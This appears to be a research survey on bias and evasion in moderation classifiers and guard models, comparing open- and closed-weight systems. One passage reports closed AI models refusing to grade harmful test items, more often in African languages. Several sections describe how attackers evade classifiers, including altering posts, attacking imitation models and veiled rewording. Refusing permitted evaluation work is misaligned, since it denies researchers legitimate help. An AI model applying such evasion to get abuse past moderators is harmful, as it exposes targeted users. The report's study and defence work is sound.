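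A difference in error rates can lead to a larger difference in suspensions. If the platform suspends anyone who gets three flags in 20 posts, and the mistakes occur at random, about 8% of people in the first group would lose their accounts after 20 harmless posts. In the second group, whose error rate is twice as high, 32% would.

A classifier can fail a group by wrongly flagging its posts or by missing abuse aimed at it. Researchers have found both failures in closed services and in open-weight models, so publishing the weights doesn't prevent them. It mainly affects who can measure and repair them.

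### How a classifier learns the bias

One source of bias is the people who label the training posts. African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, and someone who doesn't know the dialect may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. In an experiment, they also found that annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when their attention was drawn to its dialect. Some of the bias therefore came from asking people to judge tweets without information about the speaker.

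The other source is the uneven distribution of identity words in training data. Suppose 10% of all comments in a training set are abusive, but 60% of those containing the word "gay" are, because people often use it as an insult. A classifier will learn that the word itself is evidence of abuse, and may then flag "my gay brother is getting married". Training data can also draw too heavily on a few authors. In one well-known collection of tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and another may account for most of the racist ones, so a classifier could mistake one person's writing habits for signs of sexism.

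*HateCheck* (Röttger and colleagues, 2021) tested hate speech classifiers on 3,728 short cases covering 29 kinds of content. Some cases contain hate, while others only resemble it, such as counter-speech that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Perspective API did better than the research models of the time, but it still had trouble with counter-speech, negation and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. HateCheck didn't cover dialect or hate expressed without hateful words.

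Today's language models learn from far more text than those classifiers did, but little of it is in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. The paper also describes research in which models said positive things about African Americans when race was mentioned, but judged them negatively when only their dialect indicated their race. The difference was larger in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. So a model can appear unbiased in a test that names groups and still penalise the way some of their members write.

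*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested this more directly for moderation. It had four language models classify posts as hateful or not, then added either an explicit statement of the speaker's ethnicity or features of a dialect. Some verdicts flipped, and the number depended on the ethnicity, the kind of marker and the size of the model. A flip isn't always a mistake, because a reclaimed slur may be acceptable from one speaker and abusive from another. But a forum whose rules don't consider the speaker's identity would presumably want the same verdict on the same words.

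### Scores for each group

Borkan and colleagues, researchers at Jigsaw, proposed a set of measures in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that help to distinguish wrongful flags from missed abuse. The measures use the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Borkan and colleagues calculate it three times for each group, changing which posts they compare:

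| Score | Bad posts | Acceptable posts | What a low score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier can't distinguish abuse from ordinary talk about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative | Don't mention it | Mention the group | Ordinary talk about the group gets wrongly flagged |
| Background negative, subgroup positive | Mention the group | Don't mention it | Abuse of the group gets missed |

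The first score, subgroup AUC, can't replace the other two. Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 to the score of every post containing the word "Muslim". Among those posts, the abusive ones can still score higher than the harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC could be perfect. But a harmless post about Ramadan that mentions Muslims may now score higher than real abuse about something else, which the second score would detect. A forum that uses one threshold for all posts will then flag the harmless post.

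These measures can miss dialect bias because they sort posts by the group mentioned, whereas Sap and colleagues were concerned with the author's group. A classifier could do well on all three scores and still flag too many posts by Black users about topics such as football.

### What audits of closed services found

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) is the largest outside test of commercial moderation services. It covers more than five million queries sent to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API, between March and August 2024. The queries drew on four datasets, each split evenly between hateful and acceptable text. Two are especially useful to compare because Civil Comments contains long comments with fairly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus concentrates on stereotypes and other implicit hate.

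| Service | Explicit: acceptable text flagged | Explicit: hate missed | Implicit: acceptable text flagged | Implicit: hate missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

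Every service missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate, and OpenAI's service and Perspective each missed over half of the implicit hate. Perspective probably had an advantage on the explicit comments because its developer, Jigsaw, had published that dataset.

The errors also differed by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written text. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 acceptable texts. The services generally did best on texts about women, and worse on texts about LGBTQIA+, Jewish and disabled people. Most services often missed hate against disabled people.

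This comparison can mislead if one group's texts are harder to judge. Hartmann and colleagues therefore wrote 34 pairs of neutral sentences, with only the identity word differing within each pair, and compared the scores. They also calculated how much each word contributed to a score. They concluded that the services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate. Researchers had found the same fault years earlier in freely available classifiers.

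Some of these errors come from the thresholds, not the models. The AUC was usually higher than the accuracy, so a service's ranking of texts was often better than its yes-or-no verdicts. A platform could reduce these errors by choosing its own threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give better guidance on this. The results are more than two years old, and providers may have improved their services since.

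In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) examined whether different systems protect the same groups. They built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates, each combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to act. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, so any difference between groups in a system's scores must come from the group's name. They ran the sentences through seven systems, including the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose open-weight model.

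Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hate against "woke people", scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94, and for hate against Christians from 0.59 to 0.97. DeepSeek V3 scored near the middle for both groups. The systems gave high scores more reliably to hate based on sexual orientation, race or gender than to hate based on class, education or interests. Some of this difference is deliberate, since many platforms' rules protect race but not, for example, fan club membership.

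The systems would reach different verdicts less often than these numbers suggest, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on each scale. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63. By that estimate, OpenAI's average of 0.42 for "woke people" was just over its threshold.

The disagreement is harder to explain away for pleasant sentences that call a group by a slur. On such sentences about Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave 0.02 to 0.14. A forum for Black writers and a general news site might want opposite verdicts on these sentences, but if they chose a supplier on price, the verdict each got would be a matter of chance. False positives on pleasant sentences without slurs were rare. Most systems averaged below 0.02, although Perspective and Mistral's service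 averaged about 0.1, and Mistral's gave nearly the maximum score to praise of white nationalists.

The study used template sentences to hold everything else constant, but these are unlike real posts. Fasching and Lelkes also gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so the results show the models' built-in tendencies. The models might agree more if a forum specified which groups its rule covers.

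### What audits of open guard models found

Researchers use the name "guard models" for classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which mainly check chatbot conversations. In Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a team led from Turin and Hamburg tested three open guard models on sentences from web pages. Meta made the first, Llama Guard 3, and Alibaba made Qwen3Guard. The third, MD-Judge, comes from a group of academic researchers. The table gives the share of sentences each model flagged, according to whom the sentence mentions:

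| The sentence mentions | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The rates are so high because the sentences in this comparison had already failed at least one of four simple filters that developers use to clean training data. Stranisci and colleagues also counted Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as a flag. The difference between groups matters more than the rates themselves, and all three models flagged more sentences about transgender people and women.

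That difference isn't a gap in false positives, however, because the sentences about each group were different. If web pages mention women more often in pornography, a model that correctly flags pornography will flag more sentences about women. The Central American figures look like an extreme case of this. One of the four filters, a plain list of sexual words, caught 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so most of them were probably sexual advertising.

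Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. This suggests that the models flag far too much, but the students were deciding whether a sentence should stay in a model's training data, which is a more lenient test than whether it belongs on a forum. The sample was also chosen to include many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions.

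Guard models can also leave groups unprotected. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that Llama Guard 3 was good at spotting openly toxic text but had an F1 score of 17% on BBQ, a dataset about stereotypes, and zero on BEC-Pro, which is about gender and occupations. A general Llama model with 70 billion parameters, given ten examples, scored 74% and 92% on the same datasets. Meta didn't train Llama Guard to find stereotypes, and few forums would remove every sentence in these datasets. But a forum whose rules cover stereotypes would do better to give those rules to a general model than to use a guard model.

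Recognizing hate can also require knowledge that isn't in the words. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, gives an example in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), its submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. An Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust had a caption that gave the number of Jews murdered, followed by a juice-box emoji, which some people use to mean Jews because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell points out that such posts can look harmless without context. Neither kind of model will recognize what the emoji means unless its training or the platform's rules explain it.

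### Languages with little training data

Most of the tests so far are in English. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little good text for training AI models, even if tens of millions of people speak it. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared four such languages for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit. Maghrebi Arabic has about 100 million speakers, Kiswahili and Tamil about 80 million each, and Quechua about 10 million. Over 18 months, the team surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, activists, creators and people at technology companies.

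Users in all four studies worried about hate speech and harassment that platforms left up, while Tamil and Quechua speakers were particularly worried about wrongful removals. Some Quechua speakers wrote in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often didn't moderate posts in Quechua at all. That leaves speakers free to say what they like, but without help if someone abuses them in Quechua.

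People also cause many of these errors. Companies often assign moderators from one country to posts from a whole region, so a Tunisian may have to judge a Moroccan insult. Elswah and colleagues found one promising exception in JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that gives moderators posts in their native language. Its users seemed much more satisfied, though it isn't clear that a large platform could do the same. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages. They blame both the shortage of data and systemic problems in how companies build moderation tools.

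According to York and McSherry, internal Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen show that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the algorithms deleted were nonviolent, which is a precision of 23%. It can't mean that they deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, since that would have removed most Arabic posts from Facebook.

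A classifier can have a precision that low even if its false positive rate is also low. Suppose one post in a thousand supports terrorism and a classifier catches 80% of those. If it also deleted 0.27% of the other posts, its precision would be 23%. The leak shows that most of the people whose posts Meta deleted under this policy had not broken it. But it doesn't give the same figure for English, so it can't show how much worse Arabic speakers fared.

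Open-weight developers have tried to cover more languages. Llama Guard supports eight, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), which tests models in Polish. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes models trained on 1.91 million exchanges between people and chatbots in 17 languages, a dataset that relies heavily on machine translation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports the widest coverage of the three, at 119 languages and dialects.

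Qwen3Guard's training data is spread unevenly across its 119 languages. Chinese and English make up almost half of the 1.19 million examples, and 13 named languages make up 94%. The other 106 share about 67,000 examples, or some 630 each if the team divided them evenly. It probably didn't, because it mentions translating examples into only 15 additional languages. For many of the others, Qwen3Guard must rely on what the general Qwen3 model had already learned.

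It nonetheless does well in the languages that researchers usually test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores for judging chatbot responses on PolyGuard's benchmark:

| Model | English | Arabic | Russian | Other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 78% | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70% | 63% | 69% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66% | 47% | 56% | 52% |
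| WildGuard | 75% | 44% | 72% | 59% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 51% | 44% | 49% | 47% |

WildGuard is nearly as good as Qwen3Guard in English, but a forum that chose it for its English score would moderate Arabic posts poorly. Llama Guard 4 is weaker than its predecessor in every column. These rankings depend on the test, though. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a different multilingual comparison, in which Llama Guard 3 did better in Arabic (80%) than in English (67%).

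Neither comparison gives separate scores for Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua. Since PolyGuard's data is mostly translated, the Arabic in its benchmark is probably closer to formal Arabic than to the Arabic in Moroccan comment threads. Translated tests also reflect what people say in English, so they can measure whether a model understands a sentence in another language, but they won't contain insults that only local people use.

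The best evidence on African languages is *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. A language model invented scenarios set in particular countries, and native speakers checked them. The model then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. In a scenario about fake refugee charities in Goma, for example, the harmless request is for help registering a charity there, and the harmful one is for a fraudulent email. Three native speakers labeled every request, and reviewers corrected the machine translations. Because these are requests to a chatbot, the test is less relevant to forums than its languages suggest.

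About half of the guard models had an F1 score of 53% or less at deciding whether a request was safe, in a test where roughly half the requests were safe. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while other guard models tended to flag harmless ones. Closed general models mostly did well. So did an open general model, a version of Qwen3.5 that other researchers had adapted to African languages, which scored 91%. Here too, general models did better than guard models, and adapting to the language mattered more than whether the weights were open.

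When Azime and colleagues looked for a model to grade chatbot answers, they found that closed models often refused to process the text, and did so more in African languages than in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to grade 5% of the harmful items in English and 36% in the African languages. Claude Fable 5 refused 63% and 71% of the harmful items, and 3% and 11% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost nothing in English or the African languages. A Hausa-speaking moderator who relies on a closed service may therefore have more posts refused than an English-speaking one, and would need to test for this before choosing a supplier.

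### What outsiders can do with the weights

Hartmann and colleagues showed that outsiders can audit closed services, but the process was slow. Measuring how much each word contributed to the scores took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective, which accepted one query per second, and another two weeks for Microsoft's service. With a downloaded model, researchers are limited only by their hardware.

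Open weights help more with fixing a fault than with finding one. People who found bias in Perspective could only report it to Jigsaw and wait, but Azime and colleagues could work on the poor results in African languages themselves. They trained an existing open model with 270 million parameters on their own data and got results that compete with those of ShieldGemma, which is over 30 times larger. A model that small needs little hardware. Its training and test data came from the same process, which probably inflates its scores, and it still did better in English than in the African languages.

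Elswah and colleagues heard from language researchers in the four regions who had collected datasets of local dialects, often with help from students and friends, but felt that technology companies ignored them. These researchers can retrain an open model without a company's permission, but their work reaches users only if a platform adopts it. JamiiForums could do that immediately, whereas Facebook users in Tunis still depend on Meta.

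Retraining can also make these errors worse. A forum that tunes a model on its volunteer moderators' past decisions will teach it their mistakes, including any habit of misreading a dialect. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers picked up this bias from their training labels, and here the moderators' decisions serve as the labels. A forum could check for this by comparing the model's verdicts on harmless posts from different groups before and after tuning, if it has members who can judge those posts.

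### When many platforms share one model

Suppose five platforms each use a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in someone's dialect. If the classifiers are unrelated, the chance that all five flag the same post is one in 100,000, and a person who has trouble on one platform can go to another. If all five use the same model with the same rules and threshold, the chance is one in ten. A post flagged on one platform is then flagged on all of them, and each platform's appeal team would see it as an isolated mistake.

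Open weights could encourage this, because a free model that works well enough is an obvious choice for a small forum, and many open moderation models are built on a few general ones. CoPE and ShieldGemma, for example, are both built on Google's Gemma. But closed services create the same risk, and OpenAI's free moderation service may well be the more common choice.

Current systems still differ considerably. Fasching and Lelkes regard this disagreement as unfair, since people get different protection depending on where they post, and suggest combining several models to reduce it. But the disagreement also limits the damage from any one model's errors. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between guard models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two. Yet all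 three flagged more sentences about transgender people and women. If that reflects a real bias, a platform that switches suppliers may wrongly flag different posts but still affect the same groups.

Open-weight models let platforms moderate differently from one another, because each platform can write its own rules for a model that reads policies or tune its own copy of a model. A platform that runs a downloaded model with its default settings doesn't get this benefit.

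### A closed model can publish its error rates

Outsiders can learn about a model's errors without access to its weights if its maker reports those errors. On November 16, OpenAI (2026) released a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, for a new closed classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Detecting these images is a different problem from moderating text, but the card sets a useful precedent because it gives results by the child's estimated race, age and sex.

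OpenAI's classifier caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore two and a half to four times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing this and want it to investigate the cause. They add that other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs are better. One of the writers, François, also helped create ROOST, which has an interest in the classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) announces that approved organisations can use it for free through Coop.

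Publishing the weights would not have let most researchers find this gap, because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI could measure it only by partnering with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of such material. For text, outsiders can lawfully build their own test sets, as Hartmann et al. and Azime et al. did. A maker's figures are still useful, since it can test on data that outsiders don't have, but a platform has to trust them unless it can run the model on its own members' posts.

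## Whether a published classifier is easier to evade

Publishing a classifier's weights lets platforms test it on their members' posts, but it also lets abusers test it on their own. Someone who downloads the model a forum uses can check as many versions of an insult as they like without any company or moderator seeing the attempts. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection against this, because many closed classifiers are services that anyone can query. When researchers tried to evade two of those services and one open classifier, they succeeded about equally often. Secrecy probably helps more when a platform's classifier is entirely private and the only way to test a post is to publish it.

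### What secrecy can protect

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security engineers now apply this principle widely to other defences. Modern ciphers meet the standard because their methods are public and only the key is secret. Publishing the method helps experts find its faults, and if the key leaks, its owner can replace it.

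Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Classifiers fit this principle badly. They miss some abusive posts, and publishing the weights makes it easier for abusers to find posts that will get through. A classifier also has no key. A platform can keep some things secret, such as its threshold, but an abuser can partly guess them by watching which posts come down.

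Keeping a classifier's weights private doesn't always stop abusers from testing posts against it. Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API return scores to anyone with a free account, though their makers can limit queries and watch for suspicious ones, which nobody can do with a downloaded model. Abusers learn much less from a classifier that a platform runs only on its own posts, because they see only whether a post stayed up and risk an account with each test.

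### Perspective was closed and still easy to fool

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. That year, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* showed that small changes to example phrases from Perspective's website could lower their toxicity scores. The New York Times was then planning to use Perspective to screen all its comments first, with human moderators checking those it flagged.

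Google's documentation advised against using the service for fully automated moderation because the models made "too many errors". *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service had not significantly improved since the 2017 study. During those nine years, nobody outside Google could download the model, but its weaknesses were public and Jigsaw had not fixed them. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer will use the extra time to fix known weaknesses.

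### What HateBench measured

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, tested eight hate speech detectors on text written by language models. They collected 7,838 samples about 34 identity groups from six models, and people labeled every sample as hateful or not.

The best detectors on unaltered text were TweetHate, which is open, with an F1 score of 86%, OpenAI's Moderation API with 85%, and Perspective with 82%. Most detectors did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from the older GPT-3.5. Perspective's score, for example, dropped from 88% to 62%. Much of that drop came from false alarms, as Perspective correctly classified fewer than half of GPT-4's harmless samples. Swearing appeared in 53% of those samples, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

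The researchers then took 120 hateful samples that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all caught, and altered them with five automated methods. They also trained imitations of the three detectors on the real detectors' answers, altered samples to evade the imitations, and checked whether those samples got past the real detectors.

| Detector | Weights | Missed, least effective method | Missed, most effective method | Missed when altered against an imitation |
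| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API | Closed | 78% | 97% | 38–49% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Closed | 73% | 97% | 25–37% |
| TweetHate | Open | 76% | 98% | 21–51% |

The open detector was no easier to evade than the closed ones. But the researchers used the same access to all three, including the scores, so the test can't show what an abuser gains from a downloaded copy. Query limits give some idea of that gain. The most effective method needed an average of 329 queries per sample against Perspective, whose free tier allows one query a second, so an abuser would wait about five and a half minutes for each post. That would slow down a campaign of thousands of posts but would hardly hinder someone harassing one person.

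A miss counts as evasion only if the altered post is still hateful. The researchers checked 30 altered samples for each method and detector. For four of the five methods, 71% to 100% of the samples were as hateful as before. For the fifth, fewer than half were. The three detectors still missed 85% to 96% of the samples from a stricter version of the most effective method, which better preserved the meaning, and nearly all of those checked were as hateful as the originals.

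### The replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They confirmed the main findings but found that the original miss rates were somewhat too high. The original team had chosen its 120 samples using a much lower threshold for OpenAI's service than it used to score the altered versions, so the service already missed six of the samples before anyone altered them. On a fresh random selection, the miss rates for OpenAI's service and TweetHate were about six percentage points lower on average.

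The replication also tested a newer version of OpenAI's moderation model, which was about five points more robust on average and 13 points more robust against the stricter method. The least effective method still evaded it 71% of the time. Becker and colleagues conclude that human moderators remain important.

### Evasion carries over between classifiers

The real detector missed up to 98% of samples when the researchers could test against it directly, and between 21% and 51% when they had only an imitation of it. These results suggest that abusers are at a disadvantage when they don't know exactly which model a platform runs, though many of their posts still get through. The researchers needed thousands of answers from the real detectors to build the imitations, so a classifier would be much harder to copy if the forum revealed only whether each post stayed up.

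Posts altered to fool open models can also fool detectors that the attacker has never queried. In *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024), a team at Amazon altered toxic comments and tweets until they got past three models on its own machines. The team discarded altered posts that were no longer toxic or read unnaturally, then ran the rest through four other systems. It also tested harmless posts that had fooled its own models into flagging them.

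| System | Judging model | Altered toxic posts missed | Difficult harmless posts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify | Open | 36% | 2% or 81% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Closed | 22–36% | 2% or 33% |
| Llama Guard | Open | 67–77% | 3% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | Closed | 7–9% | 50–60% |

Where the table gives two figures for harmless posts, the lower one is for tweets and the higher one is for comments. The tweet figures come from only 126 posts.

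OpenAI's service missed up to 36% of these posts, although nobody had used it to create them. Detoxify's rate was about the same. Its developers trained it on comments published by Jigsaw, and Amazon's team trained some of its own models on Jigsaw comments too. A published classifier can therefore also help abusers evade platforms that use closed ones. Withholding one more classifier would do little to prevent this, because anyone can train a substitute on public data.

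The table doesn't reliably rank the models by resistance to evasion, because they also differ in how readily they flag posts. GPT-3.5 missed few toxic posts partly because it flagged so many posts, including at least half of the difficult harmless ones. Llama Guard flagged almost none of those harmless posts, so it probably missed some toxic posts because it flags few posts of any kind.

### Do open classifiers fail more often?

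Attacks on one classifier often carry over to others, which shows that classifiers often share weaknesses. This doesn't show whether open classifiers have more weaknesses than closed ones, and there is little evidence on that because most tests include few or no closed models.

*SoftHateBench* covers both kinds. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) took 4,745 hateful posts and had language models rewrite each as a calm argument with the same hostile conclusion, in three increasingly veiled versions. They ran the originals and the rewrites through twelve models. On average, the models caught 77% of the original posts and 21% of the most veiled versions. The results for six of them were:

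| Model | Weights | Original posts caught | Most veiled versions caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 92% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | Open | 58% | 42% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Open | 97% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 83% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 79% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Open | 71% | 1% |

GPT-5 mini did best on the veiled versions, but it is the only closed model in the study. Su and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3.1 as proprietary too, but DeepSeek publishes its weights. Most of the open models are also very small. Gemma 3, a general model with only 4 billion parameters, came within eight points of GPT-5 mini, while the much larger gpt-oss-20b did far worse. Differences in training therefore seem to matter more than whether the weights are public.

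Veiled hostility is also hard for people to recognise. When three annotators checked 500 of the most veiled versions, a majority judged the post hostile in only 64% of cases. Some of these posts wouldn't break a typical forum's rules, and the study didn't measure how many harmless posts the models flagged. When the researchers added the unstated premise to each post, a small Qwen model's detection rate rose from 23% to 92%. This suggests that the model can recognise the hostility once the premise is stated, but a forum would need to work out the premise itself.

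Open guard models vary widely in robustness when tested on chatbot conversations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten of them on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85%, but it scored 91% on prompts from public collections and 34% on 145 prompts written for the study. Since 135 of the new prompts were harmful, a program that flagged everything would have scored 93% on them. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

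Young suspects that developers trained some models on the public prompts, which would make their scores misleading. The new prompts may also be harder, because many resemble legitimate professional requests. Two of the models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it. A platform should therefore have a person review any output that isn't a clear verdict.

A guard model can fail even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models from three families on chatbot answers and reworded versions with the same meaning. Among the answers that a model confidently called unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one rewording that changed the verdict, compared with fewer than 1% of the answers it confidently called safe. The percentages for unsafe answers look like fractions of very small groups, such as 3 out of 4, so they are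 imprecise. But the pattern should worry moderators, because a confident flag can depend on wording that doesn't affect the meaning.

### Repairing a classifier

Open testing helps defenders only if someone fixes the flaws it finds, and anyone who has the weights can try. In *TaeBench*, Zhu and colleagues trained a small open classifier further on altered toxic posts, and its miss rate on such posts fell from 75% to 15%. But its false positive rate on difficult harmless posts rose from 56% to 75%. When the team added difficult harmless posts to the training and balanced the two kinds of post, the miss rate was 16% and the false positive rate was 53%. The classifier's score on ordinary comments hardly changed.

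Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give the same score to different wordings of the same answer, without new human labels. This reduced the variation in scores by about 58% and raised accuracy slightly. The benefits carried over only partly to styles the models hadn't seen in training. After this training, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian reversed fewer confident "unsafe" verdicts on those styles, but more confident "safe" ones.

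A platform can make these repairs to an open-weight model itself if it has someone with the skills and time, but others benefit only if it publishes the result.

Developers who publish their models do not always respond to reports about them. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, Jigsaw and the developers of the open detectors. OpenAI and Jigsaw acknowledged them, but the open developers had not replied by the time the paper appeared. OpenAI's newer moderation model may not be a response to the findings, since OpenAI released it in September 2024, before the study's publication.

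Some developers of open models organise testing. In December 2025, ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI brought 75 people together in San Francisco to work with gpt-oss-safeguard and other open models. *Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Jernite and Shen) reports that some teams looked for ways around the model's limits, while others tried policies in languages other than English or checked how it judged controversial statements without any policy. Outsiders could run some of these tests on a closed model, too. The event produced tests and prototypes, which is evidence that people look for faults in open models, but not yet that they fix them faster.

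### What a platform can still keep private

A platform that uses an open-weight model doesn't have to reveal which one. It also has other secrets, which vary in usefulness.

A policy-reading model's verdict depends on the policy text as well as the weights. A forum might publish the rule "No personal attacks" and give the model a private page of definitions and examples, which an abuser who downloads the model would have to guess. Unlike the weights, the page is easy to replace if it leaks, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. But members need to know what they may post, and secret instructions that differ from the published rule would be unfair to them and make appeals harder. It is therefore better to hide examples that help the model recognise evasion than to hide additional prohibitions.

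A secret threshold protects less. Suppose a forum removes posts that score above 0.7. An abuser who doesn't know that number can keep rewriting a post until its score is very low, though this takes more attempts. How much the threshold matters also depends on the model. Becker and colleagues found that the F1 scores of TweetHate and Detoxify barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, which suggests that most posts score near one end of the scale or the other. With Perspective and OpenAI's newer moderation model, more posts score in the middle, so an unknown threshold would leave an abuser less certain that a post will stay up.

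Changing a classifier's threshold so that abusers can't predict it can also hurt ordinary members, because the new threshold may flag harmless posts. When the replication team chose thresholds that maximised each detector's overall F1 score, Perspective flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people but also 508 harmless ones. This problem didn't appear at the thresholds used in the original study.

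Private tuning is stronger because it gives the platform a model that nobody else can download. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Roblox, the online game platform, tuned an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters on more than 384,000 examples covering many different policies. If a platform keeps such a model private, an abuser can practise only on the public model it came from. Judging by the results with imitations, some posts altered to evade the public model would still get past the tuned one. None of the studies measures how many, and a lightly tuned model may share most of the original's weaknesses.

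Account signals, such as when an account registered, how often it posts and which other accounts it resembles, are probably the most useful information for a platform to keep secret. An abuser can't learn how the platform weighs these signals from a downloaded text classifier. An abuser who knows that the platform looks for groups of accounts that post together still has to change how their accounts behave, which takes more time than changing a sentence.

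### Detection that looks beyond the wording

Platforms used behaviour to find spam long before language models could vary the text. *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. The system represents comments, users and items as a network, so it can classify a comment partly by its connections. In the company's tests on past data, it outperformed a method that used the comments and the features of users and items without the network.

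FraudSquad applies a similar idea to reviews written by language models. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports that FraudSquad improved precision by 44% over earlier methods. The article summarises a survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), but the figure comes from the paper that introduced FraudSquad, *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). There it is the largest gain on any of five datasets, and it is a difference in percentage points:

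| Spam | FraudSquad's precision | Best other method | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by Qwen2 | 92.4% | 48.1% | 44.2 |
| Written by Llama 3 | 91.0% | 78.2% | 12.8 |
| Written by a DeepSeek-R1 model | 89.5% | 75.5% | 13.9 |
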